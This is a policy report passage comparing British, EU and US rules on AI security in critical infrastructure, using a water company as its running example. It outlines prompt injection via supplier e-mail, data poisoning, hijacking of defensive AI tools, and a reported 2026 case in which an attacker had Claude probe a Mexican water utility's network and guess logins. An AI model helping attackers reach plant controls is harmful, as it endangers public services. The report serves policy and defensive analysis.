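| Have a tested off switch and fallback for each AI system | Not expressly, though a regulator could treat them as part of the general duty |
| Follow the British code on AI security | No |
| Use only AI that has passed a security test | No |

The company could therefore let an agent with broad permissions read outsiders' e-mail and change safety-critical orders without breaking any specific rule. The Drinking Water Inspectorate could still decide that this was not a proportionate way to manage the risk. To win a dispute, it would have to show what a reasonable company would have done instead, and it has few precedents to cite. The official advice against giving agents such tasks would help its case, though the advice isn't binding.

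Ministers could make the duty more specific without another Act. On the day the Bill becomes law, they would gain the power to introduce new security requirements through regulations. They could use it to require a yearly test of the fallback for any AI system that can interrupt an essential service. They would have to consult first and give operators time to adjust, so such a rule would probably take many months to come into force, even if the government moved quickly. Two months after the Bill becomes law, ministers could also begin setting priorities that all twelve regulators must pursue, and AI could be one of them.

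## The European Union's AI Act and its delayed rules for infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives AI vendors duties as a class, which the British government refused to do. Before vendors can sell certain AI systems for infrastructure, they will have to show that the systems are accurate, robust and secure. For those kinds of AI, the Act therefore comes close to limiting operators to secure systems. But these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027.

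The amendment is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It also changed the definition that determines which AI systems in infrastructure the duties cover.

### Which systems are high-risk

The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whose uses are listed in the Act's Annex III. The entry on infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It omits hospitals, railways, ports and food supply, though other parts of the Act cover some of the AI used there, such as AI in medical devices.

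Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves efficiency, convenience or automation doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The vendor decides its product's intended purpose, but even if it sold the water company's dosing model as a way to save chemicals, the model would still be a safety component if a faulty dose could make people ill.

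Recital 55, an older passage in the Act's introduction, doesn't fit this definition well. As reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". That covers a pressure alarm, because water still flows when the alarm is broken, but not a learned controller that runs a pump, because the plant needs something to run the pump. Read literally, the recital would leave out the AI with the most direct control over equipment. Recitals aren't binding, so the new definition should prevail.

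The recital also leaves out components used only for cyber security. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives draft examples of what else is in or out. AI that senses water pressure is in, as is AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Demand forecasting and predictive maintenance are out. If the water company were in the EU, its systems would probably fall as follows:

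| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing model that sets the pump itself | Yes | Its failure could endanger customers' health |
| Dosing model that advises staff | Unclear | A wrong dose could harm people, but staff and fixed limits stand between the model and the pump |
| Assistant that answers questions from manuals | No | The Commission leaves out a similar tool for network maintenance |
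| Maintenance agent | Probably not | The Commission treats AI for maintenance as one precaution among several |
| Incident-response agent | Probably not, unless its failure could endanger people | It serves only cyber security |

The two agents are the hardest of these systems to secure, and the Act would probably not class either as high-risk. The Commission reasons that other safeguards remain if a maintenance tool fails, which is sensible where those safeguards exist. But vendors don't have to assess systems outside the high-risk class under these rules, so the Act doesn't require anyone to check that the safeguards work.

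The Commission's line between high-risk and other AI is also hard to follow. In its examples, AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances every 15 minutes because it considers their link to harm indirect, though it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. In Chao and colleagues' simulation, a forecast less than 1% off was enough to make a recovery plan fail.

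A vendor can also accept that its system is on the list but argue that it poses no significant risk. The vendor must then document that assessment and register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, according to the law firm Freshfields, but the requirement remained after the negotiations.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that AI outside Annex III can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product and that product needs an outside assessment. Machinery used to be one of these products, but the Omnibus moved it to a separate track. The Commission now has to add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

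### What vendors and operators will have to do

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout its life. The vendor must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. It must also resist outsiders who try to change its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the vendor must include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

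The dosing model's vendor could do much of this today by publishing the model's average error, testing the model on altered readings, recording where the training data came from and supplying the plant with a backup controller. Article 15 doesn't list prompt injection, probably because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before agents built on language models were common. The general duty to resist attacks by outsiders would still cover it, but the word "appropriate" doesn't set a number for a vendor to meet or an inspector to check.

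The vendor assesses its own compliance with the Act by checking its quality management, design process and technical documentation, then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. National authorities can later demand the documents and impose fines, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Self-assessment is weaker evidence than an independent test, but the fines give the vendor a stronger reason to comply than a voluntary code does.

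The Act also requires a firm that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model to have a written agreement with the model's developer. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help the firm needs to comply. This rule also covers openly licensed general-purpose models, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking it. It would help a small software firm that couldn't negotiate such terms itself, though the developer can still refuse to do business with the firm.

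An operator can unintentionally become a vendor. Suppose the water company connects its assistant to the alarm system, so that the assistant decides which pressure alarms staff see. The assistant now has a safety purpose, so the company takes on the vendor's duties. The original vendor must then hand over documentation and explain the assistant's known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Many vendors will probably rule out those uses in their terms.

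Article 26 requires the operator to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. An operator that controls the input data must ensure that the data suits the system's purpose. If the operator has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities.

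That last duty is difficult to obey without a fallback, which Article 26 doesn't require. Another article requires the vendor to provide a way to halt the system safely. The company would therefore have the off switch that PauseAI UK wanted for Britain, but it might have no other way to dose the water.

### Why the duties are late

The Act doesn't require vendors to follow a technical standard, but following one makes compliance much easier. When the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Without a cited standard, each vendor has to work out what "appropriate" means and defend its answer.

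The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, they explained that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

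By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were worried enough about delays to change their procedures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a rule that lets standards skip a final vote if the public consultation goes well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

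Only one standard, EN 18286, was in use by October 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited it on 14 October. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a vendor organises its work, and doesn't set out how well an AI system has to resist attack, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything".

The Omnibus gives the missing standards as a main reason for the delay. It also cites delays in issuing guidance, setting up national authorities and adopting "common specifications", which are rules the Commission can write itself when standards bodies don't deliver. The Commission therefore shares responsibility. The Omnibus describes compliance as more expensive than expected, but it doesn't claim that secure AI is unavailable.

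### The draft standard on AI cyber security

The standard for Article 15's cyber security duty is still a draft, prEN 18282, dated May 2026. It sets out how a vendor should identify weaknesses, threats and risks, choose measures, test them and document the results. For example, it has separate requirements for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling a data poisoning attack. It also covers adversarial testing, attacks by hired testers and criteria for passing.

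The draft acknowledges that vendors can't fully eliminate the risks specific to AI, and it doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks. Where a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", a vendor can use another measure and justify it in its own documentation. That makes sense for prompt injection, which has no complete fix. But since the vendor assesses its own compliance, nobody outside the company has to agree with the justification before the product goes on sale.

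The draft goes further than Article 15's list by defining hidden instructions in documents and web pages as an attack. But its section on threats to generative models is only about a page long, compared with two for data poisoning. The standard probably won't settle how operators should secure an agent.

The public consultation on the cyber security standard ended on 15 July, according to the German standards body DIN. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standards bodies must still address the comments and publish a final text, which the Commission then reviews for substance before citing it. The quality-management standard took just under a year from the start of its consultation to its citation. At the same pace, the cyber security standard would be usable around May 2027, about seven months before the duties apply.

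So Europe isn't ready to judge AI security uniformly, but we can infer little from this about whether particular systems are secure. Engineers have the techniques to secure the dosing model, but no agreed way to show an authority that those techniques are enough. They don't yet have a technique for securing an agent with broad powers, and a finished standard won't provide one.

There is also a dispute over who writes these rules. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and a non-governmental organisation complained that the process wasn't transparent or inclusive enough. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, but her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that she still wanted improvements. DIN sells the draft from €149.80, which is a small sum for a developer, but it is odd to charge members of the public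 who want to know what the law will mean.

### Was the delay right?

The case for the delay is mainly that it avoided wasted effort. A vendor that designed its dosing model to its own reading of Article 15 in 2026 might have had to redo the work once the standard appeared. Some countries also had no authority in place to answer questions or check declarations. Careful vendors would then have spent more on compliance than careless ones, whose declarations nobody would have checked. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were pleased with the delay.

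But much of what the Act requires doesn't depend on a standard. Without one, an operator can still keep logs for six months and put trained people in charge, and a vendor can still write honest instructions and build in a way to stop the system. The EU could have applied those duties on time and postponed only the parts of Article 15 that vendors couldn't interpret. Instead it postponed all the duties for 16 months, in a year when the leading developers' own agents broke into outside systems.

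The Omnibus nearly pauses the Act for the AI that operators run in their plants, because the classification, the requirements and the operator's duties do not apply until December 2027. It does not pause the Act as a whole, and the National Law Review warns companies against reading it that way. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, for instance, already have a duty to protect those models against theft.

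The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that the supporting standards were available, with December 2027 as the latest date. The final text instead fixes the start at December 2027, even if the cyber security standard is late again. But a third missed deadline would put pressure on lawmakers to postpone the duties again.

### Systems already in use

A system that goes on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption applies to the type and model rather than the individual unit, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a dosing model in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to other waterworks for years without further certification.

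The exemption matters more for infrastructure than for most industries because plant equipment lasts a long time. A waterworks could install an exempt model in 2032 and still be using it in 2045. The exemption also discourages vendors from improving the design, since a significant change would bring in all the duties at once. It isn't obvious whether retraining a model on new data counts as such a change. Systems built on language models will probably lose the exemption sooner, because their vendors often replace the underlying model.

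A stricter rule applies to high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose vendors and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many European waterworks belong to towns, but it is unclear whether a town's water company counts as a public authority. Two neighbouring water companies using the same dosing model could therefore have different duties because of who owns them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

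Two other European laws cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks, whether or not they contain AI. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to design these products securely, fix weaknesses and provide security updates. Since September 2026, they have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting.

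The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap for high-risk AI systems. The Omnibus repeats a rule that prevents double work. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the cyber security part of the AI Act's Article 15, provided its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The vendor must still meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements.

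The Cyber Resilience Act is more useful for AI that isn't high-risk. If the water company installs its maintenance agent as software, the agent's vendor will have security duties that the AI Act doesn't impose. If the vendor offers the same agent only as an online service, it will probably have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers remote computing only when it supports a product's functions.

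Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also late. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The published standard defines "secure by design" in general terms, covering a product from its first design to its removal from use. The law also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which will be as difficult for language models as ETSI's duty to withstand attacks. Vendors will probably argue that their risk assessment justifies the remaining danger.

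The NIS2 Directive, which EU countries had to turn into national law by October 2024, applies to operators rather than products. It replaced the directive that Britain's 2018 regulations implemented and covers more sectors, including wastewater. Medium and large operators must take proportionate measures against all hazards to their computer systems, including hazards in their supply chains, and plan how to keep the service running. They must report significant incidents by the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as in the British Bill.

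NIS2 has no special test for AI, so it covers any AI system the water company uses, to the extent that the service depends on that system. In countries that have implemented the directive, a regulator can already ask how the company would dose its water without the model, or why its AI agent is allowed to cancel inspections. The regulator doesn't have to wait for a standard or decide what counts as a safety component. But like the British regulations, NIS2 holds the operator responsible for weaknesses that only the vendor can see, and it exempts most small waterworks.

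## Voluntary guidance and proposed bills in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Some operators have binding security duties, such as the mandatory standards for the electricity grid, but no federal law requires operators in general to use secure AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House nonetheless wrote that safety-critical uses of AI should entail "secure-by-design, robust, and resilient AI systems". CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* reports that the White House also wanted these systems to detect changes in their own performance and warn of attacks such as data poisoning. If that were law, the water company would have to add such alarms to its dosing model.

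The plan is a policy statement, so a private operator can ignore it without breaking any law. The White House didn't define "safety-critical" or propose new funding for small operators. The executive order on AI security that followed in June 2026 neither repeats the sentence nor puts a similar duty on operators. The plan also called for guidance on responding to incidents that involve AI. In October 2026, NIST and CISA published practices that fit that description, but these are also voluntary.

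The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had already tried a more detailed version of this approach in November 2024, when it released a framework for AI in critical infrastructure. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* describes it as a set of voluntary responsibilities for five groups, including cloud companies, AI developers and operators. Private companies could choose whether to adopt it (Boak, 2024, *Homeland Security Department releases framework for using AI in critical infrastructure*). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) contrasted the framework's recommendations with the legal requirements of the EU's AI Act.

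In January 2025, the new administration removed the members of all DHS advisory committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board, which was behind the framework. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) ended the board itself in March. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* still listed the framework that September, and operators can still use it, but the board no longer exists to revise it for AI agents.

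### The executive order of June 2026

In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished two sources of danger: weaknesses in the AI that operators deploy, and attackers who use AI against operators. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is almost entirely about attackers. It offers operators help with defence but requires nothing of them.

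The order does tell CISA to issue Binding Operational Directives, but these bind civilian federal agencies, not private companies such as utilities. On 10 June CISA issued one that gives those agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Warner Bill Would Lock In Mandatory CISA AI Threat Assessments*.

The order is meant to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to security tools. Where appropriate, these may include "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold in a classified test. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. A water utility could therefore get an unusually powerful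 model early, but the order sets no security conditions for connecting it to the utility's systems.

The order also created a clearinghouse where government and industry check reported software flaws and decide which to fix first. CyberScoop reports that the Treasury launched it in July as Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA, the defence department, operators and software providers. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) calls it the first significant operational step under this part of the order. The clearinghouse could save operators a lot of duplicated work, because a flaw in a controller used by a thousand waterworks would have to be confirmed only once. But each waterworks still has to install the patch, and participation is voluntary.

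The order's section on frontier models expressly rules out its use to create mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic seek a licence for its best models. So the administration was willing to compel a vendor at very short notice while leaving operators' participation voluntary.

Scott Orton, who runs the security company Owl Cyber Defense, expects the voluntary parts to become compulsory soon. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*, he also suggests letting utilities count security spending as a capital investment rather than a running cost, as a financial incentive. Regulators set many utilities' prices, and a utility that counts the spending as a running cost may need to raise prices now to pay for protection against future attacks. The order does not include this change. Orton's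 company sells equipment that utilities might buy with the money they invest.

### Warner's bill and the state laws

Eight days after the order, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to update the government's security plans for all 16 infrastructure sectors. Nextgov's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026) describes the existing plans as long outdated. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act of 2026* (2026), would give CISA a year to update them and then require revisions at least every two years.

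Unlike the executive order, the bill deals directly with the security of operators' own AI. Each plan would have to address sabotage of the AI systems that operators use, including their training data, software libraries and the computers they run on. Plans would also have to cover AI-assisted hacking and faked audio or video. The water sector's plan, for example, would have to cover both a poisoned dosing model and a hacker who uses AI to break into the plant.

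But every duty in the bill falls on CISA, so the bill would not require the water company to act on the new plan. Tech Jacks Solutions expects the bill to give private operators duties comparable to the federal patching deadline, but its text contains no such duties. A sector plan could still help a regulator that already has powers over an operator, by describing good practice.

The Senate referred the bill to its homeland security committee, and LegiList's *S 4728* (2026) lists no cosponsors. Even if it passes, CISA may struggle to write 16 good plans. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) published a letter to the agency's acting director less than a week after he introduced the bill, and accused the administration of "politically-motivated sabotage of CISA". Warner opposes the administration, but he was also proposing to give the agency more work.

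The binding rules specific to frontier AI are state laws, passed by California, New York and Illinois, that regulate the developers of frontier models. They apply to the developer of the model behind the water company's maintenance agent, not to the water company, so they do not stop an operator from connecting a compliant developer's model to any of its pumps.

The federal government has also been trying to limit state rules on AI. In the Action Plan, the White House proposed restricting federal AI funding to states with burdensome rules, but didn't make clear which rules it meant. An executive order in December 2025 dealt with federal pre-emption of state AI laws, meaning federal policy would override them. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes the June order as building on the December one. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself,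 but vendors now have reason to doubt how long the state duties will last.

### Should AI itself be a critical sector?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate AI as a seventeenth critical sector. Its proposed sector would include model developers, data centres, makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The group would also have Congress authorise security baselines for them. It bases its case on a test that CISA proposed in 2021, which has four conditions:

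- The sector consists of assets or systems that provide common functions.
- Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health.
- Existing rules and institutions don't adequately manage its risks.
- It would benefit from the co-ordination that designation brings.

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would bring AI companies federal help, often free of charge. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists incident response, security software and threat intelligence among the benefits. The group wants CISA to lead because CISA already manages eight sectors and works across many others.

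Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that frontier models will be covered one day, though perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. This weakens the argument on the third condition, because the government might fill the gap through existing sectors. Hayden also noted that the space and cloud industries have asked for designation, and he predicted a bureaucratic fight over who would lead on AI. The Treasury already runs Gold Eagle, and the Commerce Department issued the June order against Anthropic.

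Designation would affect the water company mainly through the security baselines. If developers had to protect their weights and test new versions to a common standard, an operator would know more about the model inside its agent. Designation alone would make the developer eligible for government help, but wouldn't require it to sell secure products or the water company to buy them.

The Mercatus Center, which generally favours free markets, doubts in its early 2024 paper *Critical Risks* that infrastructure law is a sound base for AI rules. It accepts that the dangers may justify government action but objects that the listed sectors are too broad. The official profile of the chemicals sector includes perfume and car paint, transport includes ride-sharing, and commercial facilities include casinos and 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres. By the centre's count, three of the 16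 sectors account for more than half of the American economy.

That breadth made sense for the system's original purpose. After the attacks of September 2001, the government wanted as many industries as possible to share information about threats, and including a perfume factory did little harm. Breadth matters more when a definition determines who has a legal duty. The Mercatus paper gives the example of a 2023 Senate bill whose sponsors meant to regulate only AI with a significant effect on the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. The paper argues that the bill would have covered a driverless taxi. Companies also need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. Two years after Congress required infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, CISA was still working out which companies had to report.

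The centre prefers a much shorter list of "systemically important" assets, an idea from a commission that Congress set up. This list would exclude casinos, but it would also exclude small waterworks, even if many of them relied on the same AI agent and could fail together. A legislature could avoid both problems by naming specific services, such as drinking water and electricity, and applying the duty to any AI that can interrupt them. It could then exempt small operators only from the requirements they can't afford.

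The paper also questions whether AI needs its own security rules, since it was unclear whether AI systems would be less secure than older technology. For a false sensor reading or a stolen password, a general rule may well be enough. This argument is less convincing for prompt injection, where an ordinary security audit could find every account properly protected and still miss that a supplier's e-mail can direct the agent.

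### Attackers who use AI

If Congress required a security guarantee for every AI system an operator uses, operators would lose their newest defensive tools while attackers kept using AI, because no vendor can give such a guarantee for a language model. This is probably the best argument against a strict rule, and it fits the White House's Action Plan, which urges operators, especially those with little money, to adopt AI tools for defence. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that more than 100 technology, security and financial firms have called for operators to have wider access to defensive models. Some of those firms would presumably sell the tools.

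Attackers are using AI. In January 2026 an unknown attacker got into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, and told Claude to explore it. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude found a server that connected the office to the plant's control systems and identified it as important without being told to look for it. Claude then read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the login page. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

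Claude had also written the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program that combined publicly known hacking techniques. Dragos saw no new ability to attack industrial equipment, but the attack took less time and skill. An attacker who had shown no knowledge of industrial plants found a route towards one within hours. An ordinary password was apparently enough to stop the attack. Dragos has a commercial interest in warning about such attacks, but its conclusion is fairly restrained.

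The best official evidence that attackers are using AI to target industrial equipment is an August warning from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps. The attackers search the internet for exposed Siemens controllers, then use AI to write scripts around a free software library that communicates with them. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies think the attackers are exploring targets and preparing to disrupt them, but report no physical damage. They write that AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise needed to build such tools.

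The controllers in danger are mainly those exposed to the internet, out of date or badly protected. An operator can carry out all seven of the agencies' top recommendations without AI, including listing its controllers, disconnecting them from the internet and installing patches. Attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states also exploited basic mistakes. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that many of the devices had default passwords or none, and should never have been online.

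An attacker who gets into a controller can do serious harm. IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026) describes an American victim whose attackers had disabled the safety shutdown and alarms. Operators could still change default passwords under even a strict rule on their use of AI, so much of the protection against these attacks would remain available.

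### What defensive AI adds, and the access it needs

The clearest defensive gain is in finding software flaws. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws. A year earlier, AI models had been finding a few or a few dozen. But a flaw remains dangerous until it is patched, and plants are slow to install patches. If a controller's vendor has stopped issuing patches, better flaw-finding mostly helps the attacker. Practitioners interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) believe AI is giving defenders of operational technology new abilities too. Nobody seems to have measured whether operators that use AI suffer fewer successful attacks.

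Much of this work can happen outside the plant. Siemens and the members of Gold Eagle can use AI to search their own software for flaws. A rule about which AI an operator may connect to its systems wouldn't affect them. The argument from defence therefore applies mainly to AI that runs inside the operator's network, watching for intruders or responding to them.

Those tools are also attractive targets. A tool must monitor most of a network to defend it, and must be able to close accounts or disconnect machines to stop an intruder. Anyone who takes over the tool gets the same access. Kris Bondi, who runs a security start-up, told CyberScoop in 2025 that attackers may exploit AI in security products. The attackers in the Siemens campaign disguised their scripts as monitoring tools, which suggests how such a takeover could go unnoticed. If an operator's real monitoring tool can already write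 to the controllers, an attacker who hijacks it doesn't need a disguise. Orton adds that the channels used to deliver AI tools to operators can also become weaknesses.

The water company could avoid most of this danger by giving a monitoring model only a copy of the plant's network traffic, sent out over a one-way link. An attacker who controlled the model could hide an intrusion or raise false alarms, but couldn't stop a pump. A rule could allow such tools without requiring any guarantee about the model, and reserve its strict conditions for tools that can act. Defenders would respond to attacks somewhat more slowly but keep AI's help in noticing them, which is a much smaller loss than people assume when they argue for leaving operators unregulated.

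### Resilience first

The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, wants the government to focus more on keeping services running during an attack. It held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security industry. Its *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, covering basic security, AI-enabled defence and resilience during disruptions. The coalition also wants stronger secure-by-design requirements, and in October it asked CISA for binding rules on operational technology that federal agencies own.

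The report cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (relayed by The IT Nerd, 2026, in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Conventional automation could often take over if an AI model were lost, so the other 85% would not necessarily fail. But an operator that removes its conventional automation when it installs AI would have only manual operation left, and a model can be unavailable for much longer than 48 hours, as Fable 5 was for 19 days.

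John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, thinks the coalition's advice is excellent but 15 or 20 years late. He told The IT Nerd that operators can't easily replace old equipment and sometimes can't even isolate it without disrupting the service. This is a serious objection to a law requiring every plant to modernise quickly, but a weaker objection to requiring a fallback for new AI systems. When the water company installs its dosing model, it still has the old controller and staff who know how to use it, and keeping both is much easier than replacing them ten years later.

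## What earlier binding security rules achieved

Operators can't easily replace old equipment, as Britain has been learning. In 2020 its government decided that telephone companies must remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, from their 5G networks. Other governments have imposed security rules on power companies, waterworks and infrastructure in general. These rules concern ordinary technology, but they show how operators respond when security becomes a legal duty.

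### Reading Huawei's code

Britain spent a decade inspecting Huawei equipment before it moved to remove it. In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and outside auditors checked its independence from Huawei's headquarters. A board led by the NCSC oversaw the work. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and evaluated 42 products that year, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

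The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, the text its programmers wrote. But telephone equipment runs a compiled version, which a computer produces from the source code, so the inspectors also had to show that the two matched. By the end of 2019, after nine years, they had confirmed a match for only eight product builds. Huawei also made their job harder by supplying different software to different customers. Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each one.

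The inspectors found that Huawei's code was poor. Its equipment for fixed lines had critical flaws, and Huawei's fix introduced another major one. NCSC made the company rewrite the code. Many circuit boards also ran an old operating system without mainstream support, and Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of these boards by December 2019.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's verdict got worse as the inspectors learned more. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board considered the risks "sufficiently mitigated". It could give "only limited assurance" for 2017–18, and again for 2019. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* reports that the board's next report found "no overall improvement" over three years in Huawei's software engineering and security.

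NCSC didn't believe the Chinese state had caused the defects, and it knew of no attack in Britain that had used them. The board's doubts were about careless engineering, which any vendor can be guilty of. NCSC also thought that finding so many defects showed the centre was working. Because NCSC knew what was wrong, it could tell operators how to protect themselves and tell Huawei what to repair, but the software remained poor despite the inspections.

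### Taking the equipment out

American sanctions did more than the inspectors' findings to bring about the ban. Huawei began replacing American components after US restrictions in 2019, and in its 2020 report the board expected such changes to make the risks of new products harder to manage. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from American chip technology, and Huawei had to redesign its products around other components. That July the British government decided to remove Huawei completely from 5G by the end of 2027. It estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

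The decision became legally binding in 2022, when the government sent directions to 35 companies. Its announcement, *Huawei legal notices issued*, lists an immediate ban on installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks. Companies also had to remove Huawei equipment from the core, the central part of the network, by 31 December 2023. ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024) reports that Huawei's share of 5G access networks was also capped at 35% after July 2023, and that BT's mobile company EE met this cap.

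ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline* reports that the core deadline was originally January 2023, but the government extended it after the industry called it unrealistic. BT missed the later date too, because it still used Huawei equipment for its 2G and 3G services. Comms Business' *BT misses deadline for Huawei removal* reports that Three and Virgin Media met the deadline, though Three had little to remove. The government said at the time that operators were on track for 2027.

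Outsiders can't easily check that. In March 2026 somebody asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, whether the four largest mobile companies had complied with each stage. Ofcom replied that it didn't hold that information (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It collects data on the companies' progress and passes reports to DSIT, which decides whether they have complied. Canada has a similar problem with its own deadline. Legree (2026), in *Bell, Telus unclear on timeline for removing Huawei equipment*, reports that two of the country's largest telephone companies wouldn't commit to meeting it.

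The removal has still achieved a lot, since several companies have cleared Huawei out of their core networks. But it is weak evidence that the networks now have better software. BT chose Ericsson, a Swedish company, to supply its new core, and Britain never had a centre like Banbury for Ericsson's code. The government knew Huawei's defects in detail and knew less about those of the replacement vendors. Replacing Huawei makes sense if the main worry is a hostile state, which the vendor directions in the new British Bill are also meant to address.

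### Rules for the North American grid

The United States has enforced detailed security standards on its electricity grid for much longer. NERC, a non-profit body that oversees the grid's reliability, writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding. FERC approved the first set in 2008.

The standards sort an operator's computer systems into three tiers by how much harm their loss could do to the grid. The largest control centres are high impact. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation is medium impact, and most smaller sites are low impact. Systems in the upper tiers must meet far more requirements, such as extra login checks for remote access.

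Tiers keep costs down at small sites, but they miss the combined risk of small sites that share a weakness. Suppose one company remotely controls ten wind farms of 300 megawatts for ten different owners. Each owner rates its own farm low impact, but an attacker who takes over the shared control room controls all 3,000 megawatts. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC's auditors found arrangements like this in 2026, as well as a generator that had operated above the size threshold for more than a year before it registered with NERC.

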